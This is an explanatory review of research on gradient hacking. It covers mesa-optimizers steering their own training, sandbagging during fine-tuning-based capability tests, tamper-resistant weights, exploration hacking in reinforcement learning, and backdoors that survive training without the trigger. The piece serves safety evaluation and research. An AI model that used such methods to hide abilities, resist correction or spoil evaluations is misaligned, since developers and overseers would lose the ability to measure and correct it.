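*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for outputs that do well on some objective. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for low loss, but its own objective may be something else, and it might behave well during training only so that training does not change that objective. A footnote adds that such a model would also have an incentive to bias gradient descent toward keeping its objective.

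Four months later, Hubinger (2019) expanded the footnote into a short post, *Gradient hacking*. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so Hubinger argues that a model's computation would only need to give the loss a suitable shape nearby, without changing where the loss is lowest. In a review of the post, Adam Shimi points out that each update might also weaken whatever produces that shape, which makes it hard to see how the effect could last. *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, which ranks ways an AI system could mislead alignment researchers, treats gradient hacking as the most damaging and the least likely to appear in early advanced systems.

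*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (Gao, 2021) tries to clear up some confusion caused by talk of a model "changing the loss landscape". If the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of all the weights. A model's weights are a point on this landscape and cannot change its shape. They can appear to change it only when someone looks at some of the weights and ignores the rest.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a loss of ½(b − a)². If a stayed fixed at 3, training would move b to 3, so a would control where b ends up. But gradient descent also updates a. Starting from a = 3 and b = 1, both weights move at the same speed and meet at 2. Gao had hoped to design a model in which the controlling weights stayed fixed, but could not do it in a realistic architecture and came to think the difficulty was fundamental.

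Gao concludes that any gradient hacker must fall into one of three categories:

- **Convergent:** training settles at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, and this minimum happens to serve the model's own objective.
- **Nonconvergent:** something keeps training from settling at a local minimum.
- **Nonstationary:** the loss itself changes during training, usually because the model's outputs affect its later training data.

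Gao suspects that convergent gradient hacking is unlikely because bad local minima seem to be rare in models with many weights, but admits having no rigorous argument. Rosati and colleagues considered stopping attackers by trapping their training runs in bad local minima. They rejected the idea because theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and that finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. Proofs that gradient descent converges rely on assumptions that real training often breaks. One of the proofs Gao cites does not apply to networks with ReLUs.

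### The skeptical case

Millidge (2023), in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, argues that gradient descent on fixed data leaves almost no room for gradient hacking, mainly because each training step updates every weight that affects the loss. If one part of a network causes errors elsewhere, gradient descent weakens that part, its inputs, its connections to later layers and those layers' dependence on it at the same time.

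These changes add up. For example, suppose an unwanted error in the output is the product of two weights, g and s, both equal to 1, and the loss is ½(gs)². The slope of the loss along each weight is 1, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both weights to 0.9. The error falls to 0.81, a 19% drop, although each weight moved by only 10%.

Millidge also argues that a much higher loss a little further on cannot prevent gradient descent from making an update, because each update in plain gradient descent depends only on the slopes at the current weights. If training reaches the higher loss, it reduces that loss as well. Adam also uses running averages of past gradients, but these contain no information about losses that training has not yet encountered. Genetic algorithms, which make random changes and keep those that help, would leave more room for gradient hacking because they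 do not have to take the steepest way down.

Millidge lists several ways practical training differs from this ideal, and the most relevant here is bad curvature. In a very flat region, an unwanted part of a model could last for an entire training run, like the error in weight B that took 46,050 steps to correct. Millidge expects better optimizers to remove this problem. They largely did so for the earlier defenses, but not for SpecDef.

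The developer should at least be able to see most of these exceptions by estimating the curvature and recording unusual gradients, which doesn't require understanding what the network computes. Millidge adds that the skeptical view comes partly from failed attempts to construct toy gradient hackers, which could just reflect a lack of creativity.

EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long group effort that also failed to build a good example by hand, and failed to prove that none exists. A commenter on Hubinger's post trained a digit classifier to make a particular mistake and tried to remove the gradients that would correct it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data corrected the mistake anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this.

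### The argument from tamper resistance

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, which Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute posted online, looks for better evidence than a few failed toy models provide. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model may not show by default.

The post considers a developer who will release a model only if it lacks a dangerous ability. The model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly on the test. To guard against this, the developer fine-tunes the model on questions with correct answers, then tests it on new questions from the same source. If this training reliably brings out whatever the model can do, the final score is an upper bound on its ability, but gradient hacking could make that bound too low.

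The argument that this is unlikely has three premises:

1. Engineers who control the weights, the data and the optimizer have not been able to make models resist supervised fine-tuning for long.
2. A model could influence its own fine-tuning only through its internal computation and outputs, so it has fewer means than the engineers.
3. The model is roughly as capable as a human and not hugely more intelligent than the engineers.

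If all three hold, gradient hacking of supervised fine-tuning should be hard for current models. This argument doesn't depend on whether language models have goals. It assumes the worst about their goals and considers only their ability to act on them. A commenter on *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for bringing out hidden abilities, had already suggested using tamper-resistant models as a conservative stand-in for models that resist fine-tuning.

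Griffin explains in a comment that the question matters in practice because of a recent safety case by Griffin's team. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. This one covers untrusted monitoring, in which a developer uses a model it does not fully trust to watch another model for misbehavior. The case relies on supervised fine-tuning to put an upper limit on how well a model can recognize its own output, but it had no argument to rule out gradient hacking.

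### Resistant weights exist

The post's main evidence for the first premise is TAR, but other researchers overcame its resistance within several hundred steps. Similarly, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

According to the post, TAR failed either because no weights resist fine-tuning or because such weights exist and TAR cannot find them. The post describes a proof of the first possibility as unlikely, and SpecDef's results show that the claim is too strong. When SpecDef's edits were large enough, AdamW failed at every learning rate tested, so some weights resist at least a broad range of ordinary fine-tuning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) also engineered models that passed safety tests and then failed them after one step of training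 on harmless data, which shows that a model's weights can largely determine how it will respond to later training.

SpecDef also weakens the argument that a model would fail to resist fine-tuning because engineers with more means have always failed. Engineers made ordinary fine-tuning diverge with very little effort. Their success does not show that a model could do the same, but anyone who claims it could not now has to explain why.

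The best explanation is that SpecDef requires direct access to the weights, whereas a model's computation produces only activations and outputs and cannot rewrite the weights. Hubinger says in a comment that a model that could change its own weights directly would be doing something closer to ordinary hacking.

Training changes the weights, so it could in principle produce a similar imbalance without anyone editing them, but weight decay works against this. In the chain of weights used earlier to explain SpecDef, the edit replaced a single weight of 1 with a pair, 1,000 and 0.001. The squares of that pair add up to about 1,000,000, while two weights of 1 would give the same product with squares that add up to only 2. Because weight decay pushes the sum of squares down, it would slowly even out the pair.

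The first premise therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that engineers have failed to create lasting resistance using only means a model would also have. This claim is plausible but has much less evidence. TAR used an outer training loop that no model controls, so its failure is relevant only if that loop was an advantage. The failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers fit the narrower premise better, but they were small and informal.

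### What one failed search can show

TAR is also only one way to search for resistant weights, and it relies on short simulated attacks and an approximate gradient. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training could find lasting resistance, and a 20% chance that TAR would have found it if so. TAR's failure should then lower the 50% only to 44%. Ten independent failures of the same kind would lower it to about 10%, but the methods in this field are far from independent. Several of them simulate an attack during training, as TAR does, and could all fail for the same reason.

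The post acknowledges that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good and will probably improve. The argument depends on engineers continuing to fail, so better methods would weaken it even if models became no better at gradient hacking.

The post also cautions that engineers usually add tamper resistance to a finished model, whereas a mesa-optimizer could emerge earlier and be present for much more of training. Data filtering works during pretraining, and its effects last longer than TAR's, but the post questions whether a mesa-optimizer could realistically arise from leaving out data. A filtered model also has little hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. Glarou and Jaggi's medical models are a better reason to take timing seriously, because suppressing the subject during pretraining slowed relearning far more than filtering alone did.

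### How long resistance would have to last

Engineers judge tamper resistance by whether it outlasts a determined attacker, but a sandbagging model would only need to resist training for the length of the developer's test. A test with 1,000 questions, 16 per step and three passes through the data, would take about 190 training steps. TAR's resistance lasted about 500 steps in repeated runs of one attack, so resistance too weak to stop attackers could still be enough to spoil a short evaluation.

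Developers can largely fix this by training for longer and trying several learning rates, warm-up schedules and optimizers. A lack of correct examples may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power, because repeating a few questions many times can teach a model those answers without bringing out the general ability.

In another respect, gradient hacking would be harder than what engineers attempt. Much of the resistance of TAR, SpecDef and SEAM came from the model collapsing when it was retrained, and a developer running an evaluation would notice the collapse and should discard the result. To produce a falsely reassuring score, the model would have to stay intact and appear to train normally while the tested ability stayed hidden. Most of the engineers' partial successes do not meet that condition, so the post's conclusion is more plausible than its comparison suggests.

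For supervised elicitation, the evidence indicates that a current model probably can't keep an ability hidden for thousands of steps if the developer has enough correct answers, tests on similar questions and varies the training settings. This conclusion applies best to models no more capable than the people testing them. Developers could check their procedure on a control model known to have the ability but resist tampering. If the procedure fails to bring out the ability there, its results can't set an upper bound on the ability of a model that might be sandbagging. The post suggests using tamper-resistance methods to build test models for other forms of interference with training.

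### When the model produces its own training data

The argument covers only training on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, and a solution it never attempts cannot earn a reward. In Gao's terms, the loss is nonstationary, so the model can affect what it learns. Millidge limits the skeptical case to supervised training for the same reason.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility. It defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The paper distinguishes this from gradient hacking because exploration hacking changes the data instead of acting directly on the optimization.

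To test whether a model could resist training, researchers deliberately trained language models to underperform on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore the ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Earlier researchers had hidden abilities by training models to imitate a weaker model, and reinforcement learning mostly recovered those abilities. Resistance therefore seems to depend on how the model withholds the ability.

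Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored the hidden abilities of Jang and colleagues' models. This fits the argument from tamper resistance, since a model cannot avoid training on a correct answer that the trainer supplies. But the researchers had built these models to resist reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, so the quick recovery is not a strong test. A commenter on Griffin's post suspects that exploration hacking could leave a model in a state that even later supervised training fails to change. These models did not end up in such a state, but nobody had tried to put them in one.

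The experiments also do not show that models would resist training without being taught to. According to Jang and colleagues, current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. They are limited mainly by a lack of inclination to act on such plans.

Some writers now also use "gradient hacking" to describe reinforcement learning. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (Starlight, 2026) discusses the theory that Claude 3 Opus became unusually committed to ethical behavior because training rewarded outputs in which it explained its good motives. Starlight finds the theory largely convincing but concludes that the model probably did not do this on purpose under normal training conditions. The failures of tamper resistance provide almost no evidence about this kind of influence, whether deliberate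 or not.

### Reversibility and backdoors

One comment on Griffin's post gives a more general reason for optimism. It cites a conjecture that gradient descent on random batches of data approximates Bayesian learning, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. Evidence that divides the odds by 1,000 cancels evidence that multiplied them by 1,000. If training worked this way, suitable data could reverse anything a model had learned. Another commenter doubts that training with momentum is reversible, and compares it to a physical system that loses energy to friction and settles into a state it cannot easily leave. Even if every change is reversible in principle, reversing it can take a very long time, as the two-weight example showed.

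The Bayesian comparison also shows why backdoors are a separate problem. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one that always behaves well or one that behaves well except when it encounters a rare phrase. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior on examples without the phrase, so the odds stay even no matter how many such examples the trainer uses. Gao makes the related point that two models have the same loss if they differ only on inputs missing from the data.

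Jang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained backdoors into language models and then largely failed to remove them using reinforcement learning without the trigger. The commenter who raised the Bayesian comparison suggested that a model could acquire a backdoor by influencing its reinforcement learning, and that supervised training might then be unable to remove it unless the trainer knew the trigger. Another commenter questioned how well established such influence was, and the first replied that it was possible in principle but that current models were not necessarily capable of it.

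Backdoors are less of a problem for the elicitation test than for corrective training, because the elicitation test trains the model on the ability being tested and then uses similar questions to test it. A developer who wants to stop a model from cheating may not know all the situations in which it cheats. Engineered resistance has repeatedly failed, but that is no reason to expect training to correct behavior that the training examples never bring out.
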